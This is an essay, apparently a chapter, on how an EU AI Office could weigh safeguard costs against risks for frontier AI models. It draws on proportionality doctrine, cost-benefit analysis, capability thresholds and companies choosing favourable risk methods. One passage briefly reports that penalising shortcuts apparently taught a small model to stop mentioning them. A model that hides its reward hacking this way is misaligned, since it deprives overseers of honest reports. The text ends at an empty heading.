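Deferring to experts makes most sense in a field where they mostly agree, since it then matters little which one the regulator asks. Baig, Joren and Benton published some evidence on this in *TASTE* in August 2026. They collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with expert labels showing which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that a human expert would match these labels 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best AI model they tested matched them 60 percent of the time, so the AI Office could not then have made up for its lack of staff by asking a model for such judgements.

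The human figure suggests that experts agree only to a limited extent. If two experts each match the labels 77 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with each other on only about 65 percent of the pairs. A developer could exploit this by consulting several experts and submitting only the favourable opinions. On the same assumptions, at least one of three experts will depart from the label in more than half of all cases. The AI Office should therefore ask developers for every expert opinion they obtained.

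The study tested judgements about which research looks more promising, which are harder to make than a count of how many requests a filter misses. Its result therefore has little bearing on measurements, which other people can repeat. It is more relevant to questions such as whether a new safeguard will still work on next year's models. If a regulator defers to one expert on such questions, its answer will depend largely on which expert it chose.

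### Deference that developers have to earn

A regulator with 36 evaluators can't decide every question from scratch, so it has to rely on developers to some extent. It could trust a developer's judgement to the extent that the developer has supported it. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to government agencies in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), holding that the weight of an agency's opinion depends on its "power to persuade", which in turn depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus distinguishes deference as submission, where a court accepts a decision, from deference as respect, where it pays serious attention to the reasons for the decision.

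An AI developer would earn deference by disclosing its reasoning and data and letting independent people check them. For example, it might report that its filter misses one dangerous request in a hundred, hand over the test records and let outsiders repeat the test. If they get a similar result, the AI Office can accept the figure and spend its time elsewhere. If the developer offers only the figure, the AI Office should treat it as a claim that still needs evidence.

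How far a regulator should defer also depends on whether a finding serves the developer's interests. Google reported that a penalty for shortcuts had apparently taught a small model to stop mentioning them. This was an admission that a safeguard had failed, so a regulator could largely take it on trust. Anthropic reported that a way around its filters gave attackers almost nothing new. That finding suited the company, so the AI Office should check it before relying on it.

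How much deference is reasonable also depends on the question.

| Question | The AI Office's deference to the developer | An EU court's deference to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| How many dangerous requests does the filter miss? | High, if outsiders can repeat the test | High, if the evidence is accurate and complete |
| How likely is an attack that gets past it? | Low, because experts disagree and the developer has an interest | High, if the Commission has dealt with contrary evidence |
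| How much risk is acceptable? | None, although the developer proposes the criteria | High, within the limits of the Act |
| What does the Act require? | None | None |

Critics object that such a system rewards paperwork. A large company can hire people to write hundreds of pages of reasoning, commission friendly studies and answer every question. A start-up with equally good safeguards may have nobody to do this, and so be trusted less. The regulator may also start judging the documents instead of the safeguards, because documents are easier to judge.

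The end of the bond dispute gives this objection some support. After the German court demanded a reasoned assessment, the ECB supplied one, parliament accepted it and the judges did not examine its substance. *What remains of the "right to democracy"?*, by Bündnis Bürgerwille, a campaign group critical of the bond purchases, quotes the economist Volker Wieland's worry that "only a long essay" may be enough. The group had an interest in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable, because a duty to give reasons does not protect anyone if an authority or a company can satisfy it just by writing more.

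The AI Office can reduce the problem by giving weight to evidence that is easy to provide and hard to fake. It could limit the length of reports and ask for the raw test records instead. It could also ask developers to predict the results of outside tests. A company whose predictions are repeatedly right has earned some trust, even if its reports are short. For small developers, the AI Office could run the most important tests itself, so that they do not have to pay for a large compliance department.

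Random checks would also help. Suppose the AI Office repeats a random tenth of the tests that a company reports. If the company misreports twenty results, the Office has about an 88 percent chance of repeating at least one of those tests, but the chance is only 10 percent if the company misreports a single result. Random checks therefore discourage habitual exaggeration but can easily miss one crucial false figure, so the AI Office should always repeat the few tests on which a release mainly depends.

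A developer can disclose information to the regulator without publishing it. A full public account of how a virus filter fails would help attackers, but the developer can show such details to a small group who must keep them secret, as with the ECB's classified papers. The public then has to trust that group, which is easier if its members are independent of the company and publish their conclusions, including any disagreements.

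## Can costs be weighed against risks in a principled way?

At the balancing step, a regulator considering a stricter virus filter has to decide whether the extra protection is worth the burden. Testers can count the requests it blocks, but they can't measure how heavily a researcher's lost week should weigh against a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic.

Some legal scholars think that anyone who claims to weigh such different things is only expressing a preference. Robert Alexy has written the most detailed defence of the view that balancing can be rational.

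### Alexy's two laws

In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy (2003) treats constitutional rights as principles that the state must realise as far as it can. The tests of suitability and necessity require the state to drop or replace a measure if doing so would advance one principle without setting back any other. Balancing applies to the remaining cases, where advancing one principle always sets back another.

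Alexy's first law of balancing is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing principle. His second law, set out in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), is that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. Germany's Constitutional Court had similarly demanded better evidence for harsher restrictions in the pharmacy judgment.

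To apply the first law, judges grade the harm on each side as light, moderate or serious. In one of Alexy's examples, the German court regarded the duty to print health warnings on tobacco products as a light interference with the companies' business, whereas a total ban would have been serious. Since smoking is very dangerous, the court found it obvious that the duty was justified.

A harder case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered this a serious interference with free expression, because it could discourage the magazine's staff from continuing to work as before. The court found that the first insult did moderate harm at most, since it appeared among similar jokes about other people, and that it did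 not justify the award. The second insult was humiliating, so the harm was also serious, and the court let the award for it stand.

The judges compared the harm of awarding damages with the harm of refusing them, using the same three grades for both, so they did not need to put a value in marks on the insult.

Alexy expresses this reasoning as the weight formula. For each side, a judge multiplies three numbers, and then divides the result for the burden by the result for the harm that the measure should prevent:

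(intensity of burden × abstract weight × reliability) ÷ (intensity of harm × abstract weight × reliability)

Intensity is 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Abstract weight is a principle's importance apart from the case, on the same scale. For example, life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. Reliability is 1 if the factual assumptions are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

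The measure is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, and the authority may decide either way. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that a tie does not defeat the measure because, on the usual definition, an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs the benefit.

### A safeguard in the formula

Suppose the AI Office wants a developer to adopt a stricter virus filter. An outbreak would be a serious harm (4), and the filter would plausibly help prevent one (1/2), so the case for the filter scores 4 × 1/2 = 2. The filter would certainly (1) impose a moderate burden (2), so the case against it scores 2 × 1 = 2. If both sides have the same abstract weight, the ratio of the scores is 1, which is a tie.

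The table shows what happens if the evidence is better or worse, and if the regulator assigns an abstract weight of 4 to life and 2 to the freedom to run a business.

| Evidence that the filter would prevent harm | Result with equal abstract weights | Result if life counts 4 and business 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, justified | 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, justified |
| Plausible | 2 ÷ 2 = 1, tie | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, justified |
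| Not evidently false | 2 ÷ 1 = 2, not justified | 4 ÷ 4 = 1, tie |

With equal weights, the evidence is too weak to justify the filter. Giving life the higher weight makes the filter's expected benefits equal to its costs on the same evidence. But the higher weight is hard to defend if the filter also delays vaccines, because the delay puts lives at risk too.

The result also depends on the values assigned to the grades. Alexy doubles the value at each grade because rights become stronger at an increasing rate as interferences with them become more severe. If the three grades counted 1, 2 and 3 instead, plausible evidence of a serious harm would count for 1.5 against a burden of 2, and the filter would fail rather than tie. Alexy admits that the numbers only illustrate the structure of the argument, and that the real premises are judgements about how serious, important and certain things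 are. The AI Office should therefore not treat a result of 0.9 or 1.1 as a finding.

The formula is more useful for discovering what a decision assumed. In the German court's cannabis case, the judges upheld a criminal ban although they thought parliament's factual assumptions were only plausible. Alexy works backwards from that decision. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, the assumptions behind it were only plausible, which halves the score to 2. The ban's restriction of liberty was certain, so its score is not reduced, and the judges could uphold the ban only if they considered that restriction moderate at most. A reader who thinks a criminal ban is a serious restriction can see that this is where they disagree with the court.

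Alexy's ties also raise the question of who may decide them. In constitutional cases, elected lawmakers may choose either option. A court following Alexy would likewise accept the Commission's decision in a tied case, whether or not it demanded the filter. A developer has no comparable claim to this freedom, because nobody elected it to decide how much danger the public should bear. Yet under the Code the developer chooses first, so in practice it can settle every tie in its own favour unless the AI Office examines the case. British safety law avoids this by letting a company refuse a safeguard only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

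### Weak evidence and enormous harms

The second law of balancing suits a court that protects citizens from the state, since the state should not close pharmacies on a guess. The precautionary principle, by contrast, supports acting on serious risks before the evidence is certain. In the formula, a serious harm supported by the weakest evidence counts for 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as a light harm that is certain to happen, so a possible epidemic would count for no more than a nuisance that is sure to happen.

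The size of this discount is a choice about how cautious to be. OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable", a matter of degree, and says the trade-offs often remain implicit. If the weakest evidence counted for 1/2 instead of 1/4, the benefit of the filter in the bottom row of the table would equal its burden, even with equal weights. A regulator that uses such a formula should therefore publish its discount before it knows which cases' outcomes will depend on it.

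Reliability is also different from probability. If excellent data show a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak each year, the evidence is reliable but the outbreak is unlikely. The formula includes the quality of the evidence but has no separate term for the probability of harm. The AI Office would have to grade the risk as a whole, combining probability and severity as the AI Act does, and then judge separately how reliable that grade is.

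A scale with three grades is also too coarse for catastrophes. A wave of credit card fraud could reasonably count as serious, and a pandemic can't count as anything higher, so both get a 4. Alexy offers a finer scale that divides each grade into three, giving nine values that double from 1 for a trivial interference to 256 for an extremely serious one. If the filter's burden is in the middle of the moderate range, it counts for 16. A pandemic at the top of the scale counts for 64 even on the weakest evidence, so it easily justifies the filter. The fraud, at the bottom of the serious range, counts for only 16 on the same evidence, so it ties with the filter's burden.

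This helps, but the pandemic still counts only four times as much as the fraud. A pandemic that kills 10 million people is a million times as deadly as an accident that kills ten, and no verbal grade captures such a difference. Alexy doubts that anyone could apply a much finer scale, and asks what "seriously slightly moderate" would mean. For the largest risks, a regulator needs both grades and estimates of how many people could die.

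### Comparing things that have no common unit

The most famous objection to balancing is that the two sides are incommensurable, meaning that no single unit measures both. Justice Antonin Scalia raised it in *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises, Inc.* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Ohio's time limits for suing out-of-state companies. He compared balancing to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

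Three justices took up the objection in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, and producers in other states complained about the cost. Under an older precedent, such a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought judges could not weigh the producers' money against Californians' moral concerns, and wrote, "Your guess is as good as ours." *Commerce in the Balance* (Jordan, 2024) recounts that the other six justices apparently thought such weighing was possible. The court still upheld the law, because some of the six did not think the producers had shown a substantial burden. *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (2023) describes Gorsuch's approach as a break with the court's earlier cases.

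Jordan distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable ones. Values are incommensurable if they can't be measured in a common unit, such as euros. They are incomparable only if neither is better and they are not equally good. People compare incommensurable things all the time, for instance when they choose between a better-paid job and one with a shorter commute. Jordan warns that if courts treated every such choice as impossible to reason about, much ordinary legislation would be arbitrary, because legislatures have to make the same comparisons.

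The Brazilian legal scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva defends balancing on similar grounds. A judge only has to decide whether a particular gain justifies a particular loss, not whether life in general is worth more than commerce in general. An hour's delay in releasing a model is clearly justified if it removes a likely route to an epidemic, even without a common unit for comparing the two. Afonso da Silva accepts that calling a harm "serious" is a value judgement, but so are many premises of ordinary legal reasoning, and judges can give reasons for them.

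Alexy makes a related point about the insult and the 12,000 marks. They are very different things, but judges compare their importance from the point of view of the constitution. For the AI Office, the common point of view would be the AI Act, whose purposes are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to support innovation. The Act doesn't rank these purposes in every case, but it gives people a shared basis for argument.

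Easy comparisons show that unlike things are sometimes comparable, but not that they always are. Critics can accept the example of the one-hour delay and still doubt that people decide the hard cases by reasoning. *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* describes their suspicion that balancing in those cases is a "rationalization", a rational explanation for a decision made on other grounds.

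The philosopher Ruth Chang has suggested that some options are neither better, worse nor exactly equal, but "on a par". A small improvement to one of two exactly equal options would make it the better choice, but may not if the options are on a par. If a regulator can't decide whether a filter is worth its burden, making it one euro cheaper to run doesn't make the decision any easier, so its benefit and burden were probably not exactly equal. Alexy's rough grades don't settle the decision either, because a moderate burden that falls by one euro is still moderate. Both approaches leave some cases in which a regulator could reasonably decide either way.

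### If balancing is only moral argument

In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, the constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis calls proportionality a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". Kai Möller replies in *Proportionality* (2012) that this criticism applies to one version of the proportionality test. In ordinary language, "balancing" can also mean considering all the reasons on both sides without claiming to measure them.

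Möller uses a distinction by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. If two values are strongly incommensurable, there is no basis for preferring either. If they are weakly incommensurable, calculation can't settle the choice, but moral argument still can. The constitutional scholar Grégoire Webber claims that reason cannot determine the choice between laws when people judge them by several criteria. Möller points out that almost every policy involves several criteria, so nearly any decision would then be acceptable. By that reasoning, an AI developer that saved €1,000 by leaving open a known route to a pathogen would have made no mistake, which is very hard to believe.

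Francisco Urbina, another legal philosopher, argues that this defence faces a dilemma. If balancing means finding the option with the most total value, it requires a common measure that doesn't exist. If it means open-ended moral argument, the law gives the judge almost no guidance, and the judge might as well stop talking about weighing.

Möller considers what would happen if judges dropped the proportionality test. Diane Pretty, a British woman with motor neurone disease, wanted her husband to be allowed to help her die when her condition became unbearable. A judge who reasoned about this case in purely moral terms would first exclude reasons the state may not rely on, such as religious doctrine. The judge would then ask how likely people were to abuse a right to assisted suicide, whether a special procedure could prevent abuse, and finally whose interests mattered more. These steps are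 close to the four steps of the proportionality test.

This answers half of Urbina's dilemma. The test puts the argument in order and rules out some bad reasons, but Urbina is right that it provides no method for answering the last question. A regulator that reaches this question has to make a moral judgement and defend it.

Jordan has a different reason for objecting to balancing in the pork case. California could have banned the pork because of its consequences for animals, or because its citizens refused to take part in cruelty whatever the consequences. A court that weighs costs against benefits imposes the first way of thinking on a state that is free to choose the second. This objection is weaker against the Commission, because EU law requires it to act proportionately, and stronger against a developer that builds its own moral framework into its risk acceptance criteria without telling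 anyone.

### When rights lose their priority

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection. He argued that a right should normally defeat ordinary policy goals, but that balancing makes it one consideration among many, which a large enough public benefit can outweigh. In a passage that Alexy quotes, Habermas calls the special status of rights a "fire wall" that collapses under balancing. Webber similarly objects that people no longer have a secure right if a court may always find a good enough reason to override it.

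Alexy answers that balancing contains its own fire wall, because the reasons needed to justify an interference grow faster than its severity. On the nine-grade scale, imprisoning someone for life for throwing a cigar stub into the street has a burden of 256 and a benefit of 1. Some violations, such as humiliating a disabled person in public, come so close to destroying a person's dignity that hardly any reason could justify them.

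Barak, the former president of Israel's Supreme Court, replies that balancing doesn't reduce the scope of the right itself, because the court decides only whether the state may limit its exercise in this case. Barak also insists that judges compare only the additional benefit of a measure with the additional harm it causes. This made the question in the Beit Sourik case much narrower than whether security matters more than farmers' land.

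Möller adds that the first step of the test can exclude some goals altogether. The European Court of Human Rights once weighed free expression against the feelings of Austrian Catholics who were offended that a film was being shown in a private cinema. Tsakyrakis thinks those feelings should have counted for nothing. Möller largely agrees, but blames the court rather than the test, because the court accepted protecting those feelings as a legitimate aim.

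These replies show that balancing can protect rights strongly, but not that it always does. Alexy's fire wall depends on how judges grade an interference, and a court that grades one as moderate when others would call it serious can still remove most of the protection.

### Do the steps expose preferences or hide them?

The American legal scholar Aleinikoff (1987), in *Constitutional Law in the Age of Balancing*, defined balancing as identifying, valuing and comparing competing interests. He objected that judges rarely explain how they arrive at the values they assign. Without a scale independent of their own preferences, judges can reach almost any result by calling one interest "compelling" and another "slight".

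Using numbers doesn't remove this problem. *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* warns that a judge could choose figures for the weight formula that produce the result they want, while playing down or ignoring relevant arguments. In *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis suggests that judges like proportionality partly because it calms their anxiety about whether they have the authority to make such decisions. A regulator criticized by both developers and the public could want a formula for the same reason.

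Defenders answer that a judge who has to state each grade is easier to criticise than one who announces only a result. The cannabis case supports them, because Alexy could work out the hidden grade only once the court had acknowledged that the evidence was weak. The steps make it harder to hide a preference only if the decision-maker states and justifies each grade.

The choice of what to weigh can also determine the result. Jordan notes that California's pork law would probably make some people buy chicken or beef instead, benefiting other farmers, and that less crowded pig farms might be better for the environment. Counting these effects makes the judges' task unmanageable, but they have to explain why if they leave them out. The AI Office has the same problem with the virus filter. If it counts the vaccine that a blocked researcher might have discovered, it should also count the copycat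 attacks that a first successful attack might inspire.

If balancing were reliable, two panels of judges with the same evidence would usually agree. There is little systematic evidence on whether they do, and individual cases suggest they may not. In *Hatton*, residents near Heathrow Airport complained to the European Court of Human Rights about noise from night flights. One panel decided in their favour, and a larger panel then decided for the British government. The number of residents and the value of the flights had hardly changed, but the judges disagreed about how much noise the residents should have to tolerate. One overturned decision proves little, though, since the cases courts hear on appeal are the hard ones.

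*Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that Alexy's theory of balancing accurately represents what Germany's Constitutional Court does. If the paper is right, the court's long experience with proportionality is weak evidence that the weight formula works, and refuting the formula would not refute the court's practice.

The AI Office could collect better evidence about its own judgments by giving the same file to two teams that don't confer and comparing their grades for the harm, the burden and the evidence. If the teams agreed on the burden but not on the evidence, the Office would need better data. If they agreed on the facts but not on whether the filter was worth it, the disagreement would be about values, and the Office's political leaders should resolve it openly.

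Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, agrees with the legal scholar Niels Petersen that objections to balancing have practical force only if the critics can offer a convincing alternative. The US Supreme Court tried one in 2022, when it told lower courts to stop balancing in gun cases and compare modern gun laws with historical ones instead. Girgis (2025) calls this the high point of the court's effort to avoid balancing, and observes that the real dispute is whether only those who write rights into law may balance, or also those who apply them later. A historical test would help little with frontier models, which have almost no history of regulation.

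### When lives and money replace rights

Most of these objections concern rights such as free speech and privacy. Decisions about AI safeguards often involve weighing lives against money and convenience, and this changes how strong each objection is.

Habermas's objection is weaker when applied to developers' rights and stronger when applied to the public's. EU law protects the freedom to run a business, but hardly anyone thinks a company's interest in lower computing costs should automatically override public safety. Someone who might die in an epidemic has a right to life, and can object that a regulator should not trade it for cheaper software.

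The lack of a common unit is also less of a problem when the harm is loss of life, because regulators such as HSE already put a monetary value on preventing a death. It remains a problem for other systemic risks. Harmful manipulation, for example, could damage people's ability to form their own opinions or vote freely, and nobody has a convincing price for that.

Preferences are easier to detect when they are stated as numbers that others can check. A regulator that values a prevented death at €2 million in one case and €10 million in the next has to explain the difference. But if the chance of the harm is uncertain by a factor of 100, the choice of estimate can hide a preference as effectively as vague wording can.

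The strongest new objection is that the people who bear the risk often don't profit from it. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer €100 million and cause strangers an average of €60 million in damage. The total is still positive, but the strangers lose €60 million on average and gain nothing. Most people would judge this differently if the developer's own customers had accepted the same risk in return for the same benefits.

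The developer could compensate the victims. This is a good answer for ordinary damage, and liability law tries to enforce it. It fails for a catastrophe, because the dead could not receive the money and the total would be far more than any company could pay. At €2 million per death, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would cost €20 trillion.

Möller shows that a common unit does not solve this problem. If the state killed one person to save five others with the organs, it could measure both sides in lives, yet it would still impose a disproportionate burden on the person it killed. Similarly, a model that helped doctors save 100 lives a year would not automatically be acceptable if criminals used it to kill 50 other people.

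The comparison is limited because in the transplant case the state deliberately kills a particular person, whereas a developer creates a small risk for many people and hopes that nobody dies. Societies accept many risks of that kind. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from roads. Outsiders may benefit from AI models too, through better medicines or cheaper services. The AI Office should therefore ask separately who gains from a release, who could be harmed, and whether those exposed to the danger get any real share of the benefits. A large profit for the developer should not by itself justify a serious risk to strangers.

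### What cost-benefit analysis adds

Cost-benefit analysis converts all the effects of a measure into money and recommends the measure if the benefits exceed the costs. It can reflect differences in scale that Alexy's grades miss, since 10 million deaths count a million times as much as ten. It also lets a regulator compare safeguards and find which prevents the most harm for the same money. But it includes several value judgements that are easy to overlook.

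One is the monetary value placed on preventing a death. The better filter in the earlier invented example failed an ordinary cost-benefit analysis at €2 million per death prevented, but it would break even at €10 million. The US Department of Transportation has used values above $13 million, which would justify the filter. The same filter could therefore fail in Britain and pass in the United States on identical facts.

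Another judgement is how much to discount future benefits, which economists usually give less weight than present ones. At a rate of 3 percent a year, preventing a death 50 years from now counts for only about 23 percent as much as preventing one today. There is good reason to discount money, because people can invest it, but it is much less obvious that a person's death matters less because it happens later. The choice of discount rate greatly affects the estimated value of a safeguard against a slow or permanent loss of control over AI, but hardly affects that of a filter that prevents attacks this year.

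Cost-benefit analysis also normally counts a euro the same no matter who gains or loses it, so the release that cost strangers €60 million would pass. An analyst can correct this by giving extra weight to losses that fall on outsiders, but then has to choose the weight.

Finally, multiplying probability by severity makes a 1 in 1 million chance of 10 million deaths equivalent to ten certain deaths. Some people accept this because they think each death matters equally, however many others occur. Others think a pandemic is worse than the sum of its deaths, since it could also destroy hospitals, governments and the ability to recover. To include those losses, an analyst must either estimate them or give catastrophes extra weight.

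For some harms, even a rough price is misleading. When the Commission assessed the likely effects of the AI Act, it concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the impact on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes award money for violations of these rights. An EU court recently ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data had reached another country unlawfully. Because that sum compensated one person after the event, it would be odd to conclude from it that a company may violate anyone's privacy as long as it earns more than €400 by doing so.

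Möller's reading of *Hatton* shows how the two methods can differ. Möller thinks an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have made the case easy, because the flights were worth a great deal and the few residents affected could have moved elsewhere in London. The judges found it hard because they also asked how much a small group should have to suffer for everyone else's benefit. A regulator of AI safeguards needs to ask that question as well as measure the gains and losses.

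### Looking at severity first

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines how the Act combines probability and severity. The Act sorts AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk uses, and the paper mainly covers the rules for these systems rather than Article 55. But the Act's definition of risk is the same for both.

Multiplying a harm's severity by its probability can make an extreme harm look minor if it is unlikely enough. The authors think the Act implies that a regulator first asks how severe a harm would be, and estimates its probability only if it is severe enough. Their example is the Act's general ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. The ban has some exceptions, but otherwise it applies because the intrusion is so severe, without any calculation of how likely harm is.

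Whether a regulator starts with severity or with expected deaths can change what it investigates first. Suppose one model creates a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, while another gives bad medical advice that kills 12 people every year. Multiplying probability by deaths puts the second model first, because it causes an average of 12 deaths a year and the first causes 10. A regulator that starts with severity looks at the pandemic first. The Code already partly starts with severity, because it requires developers to examine biological weapons and loss of control for every model with systemic risk, before anyone knows how likely they are.

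A regulator can't choose which safeguards to require by severity alone, since people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. A regulator that ignored probability would demand protection against the purely hypothetical risks that the court excluded in *Alpharma*, and might neglect harms that are individually small but very common. Gasiola and colleagues therefore combine the severity-first order with balancing. They would weigh the possible harm against the benefits of the system's purpose, and then the reduction in risk against the costs of regulation. A regulator that follows them has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If a filter blocks vaccine research, for example, the regulator could count the research as a benefit of the model and its loss as a cost of the filter.

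The paper also accepts that severity can be judged without putting a price on harm. A regulator can rank harms by severity, as Alexy does, and can learn from how courts have ranked similar ones. Such rankings are useful for deciding what to examine first, but less useful for deciding how much to spend, because they show that one harm is worse than another but not by how much.

### How companies could game the method

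Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers could choose whichever method makes their risk look smallest, which they call "risk hacking". A provider can do this without falsifying any data, by choosing favorable definitions.

A risk estimate could start by specifying the event whose probability it reports. Suppose there is a 1 in 1 trillion chance that any single request to a model leads to a disaster. If users send a billion requests a day and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 31 percent, and this yearly figure is the one that measures the danger to the public.

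A company could also estimate probability only from past events. If nobody has recorded an attack, this method gives a probability of zero, and therefore a risk of zero, however severe an attack would be. The authors point out that the method also rewards companies for collecting less data. A developer that deleted its records after a day would probably discover fewer attacks than one that kept them for a month, so its model would look safer.

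When an estimate is uncertain, a company can choose the bottom of the range. In the earlier cyberattack example, the developer could avoid vetting its users by calling the low estimate realistic. Regulators can make the opposite mistake by always choosing the highest figure, which would justify almost any restriction.

The Code leaves frontier developers a good deal of room for this, because they write their own risk acceptance criteria. Even a thorough explanation to the AI Office can rest on a definition that suits the developer. Public authorities could set fixed limits instead, but they would also need to fix how risk is measured, since a company that can choose its own method can get under almost any limit.

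Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability. For a virus filter, the AI Office could require low, middle and high estimates of the chance of a disaster per request and per year. If the filter is justified under all of them, the choice of method doesn't matter. If it is justified under only some, the developer should have to say which choice makes the difference and why that choice is right. A developer that switches to a new method for its next model should also report the result under the old one, so that the AI Office can see whether the risk has fallen or only the method has changed.

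## Would fixed limits or disclosure duties work better than case-by-case judgement?

Critics of balancing complain that nobody can predict the result. A developer that installs a virus filter today can't be sure that the AI Office will consider it good enough next year. Lawmakers could instead fix limits in advance, or make developers publish safety plans and follow them. They could also let officials decide each case without a set test, which is faster but even harder to predict. Someone still has to weigh safety against cost under all of these systems, though often earlier and sometimes out of public view.

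### Numerical limits on risk

In American aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. British nuclear regulation also has an upper limit, the Health and Safety Executive's top band of risk.

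Once an aviation authority has set the acceptable chance of a failure at one in a billion, its inspectors don't have to judge whether a safer rudder is worth the price. Every manufacturer must meet the same limit and knows it years ahead. Courts can also apply a numerical limit easily. Sweden won the Paraquat case largely because the judges could compare the measured exposure with a legal limit.

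Nobody can observe such a low failure rate directly, because confirming it with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a plane has three separate hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 flight-hours. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation works because engineers have tested each part and know how it breaks. An AI model's safeguards don't fail independently, because an attacker who gets past one keeps working on the next.

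Suppose the EU limited the yearly chance that a model causes an outbreak to 1 in 1 million, and experts' estimates for one model ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. The developer could cite the lowest estimate to show that the model passes, and a critic could cite the highest to show that it exceeds the limit tenfold. They would no longer argue about whether a better filter was worth its cost, but would argue just as hard about which estimate to use.

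A risk limit for each model also doesn't cap the total risk. If 15 companies each offered four models, and every model just met a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be almost 6 percent. More flights also mean more plane crashes, but a plane crash doesn't kill millions of people, as an AI disaster might.

### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards, instead of limits on the probability of harm. Testers can measure a model's abilities before anyone gets hurt, but not the chance of an outbreak.

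*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a good threshold as one half of an if-then rule. If a model reaches a stated level on a measure of danger, its safeguards must reach a stated level on a measure of strength, and if they can't, the company pauses. For example, once a model can guide a novice through 80 percent of the steps for making a known pathogen, the developer might have to show that paid testers found no serious flaw in its filter in 250,000 attempts. A regulator would only need to check two test results.

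However, a model's ability is only a proxy for its risk. *Open Problems* objects that these thresholds often ignore factors outside the model, such as who might attack and how. They also work poorly for some harms, since testing a model's ability reveals little about its effect on fundamental rights. Companies also apply the thresholds differently. Meta's stop a release or further development, and Meta describes its safeguards only in general terms, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's trigger specific safety and security standards. The same test score could therefore stop one company's model but only lead another company to add a filter.

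In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, published in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable meaning. On major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody has identified yet.

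These scores measure written promises rather than conduct, and the companies may have revised their frameworks since. SaferAI also based its criteria on a standard that one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. But much of the vagueness was avoidable, because a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. That comparison depends less on how high the standard is than the scores themselves do.

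The best commitments scored 75 percent on governance (who decides and who checks) but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Regulators could probably write firm rules now on matters such as appointing a risk officer or explaining every change to a framework, but firm limits on the risk itself will be harder to write.

### Choosing a convenient baseline

The marginal risk that many developers report depends on the baseline they choose. *Open Problems* found at least four baselines in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. The choice can make the same model look dangerous or harmless. In this invented example, the new model creates a 12 in 10,000 chance of a major attack each year.

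| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The world before such models | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |
| The company's previous model | 8 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| A competitor's latest model | 11 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If ten successive releases each add only 10 percent to the risk of the one before, the last carries 2.6 times the risk of the model that preceded them all. *Open Problems* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

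Comparisons with existing technology can work under stricter conditions. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "overall at least as good", which forbids a new system from being even slightly riskier than the existing state of the art. A railway engineer can compare a new signalling system with the accident record of the old one. An AI regulator could similarly set one baseline for all developers, fix its date, and allow a more capable model onto the market only if stronger safeguards made up for the added danger.

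The Code has a relative rule of its own, which exempts a developer from protecting a model against theft under Commitment 6 if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little from it. But the rule also makes every developer's security duties depend on what the least cautious company decides to release. If one developer published the weights of a very capable model, the others could stop protecting all their weaker models.

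### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

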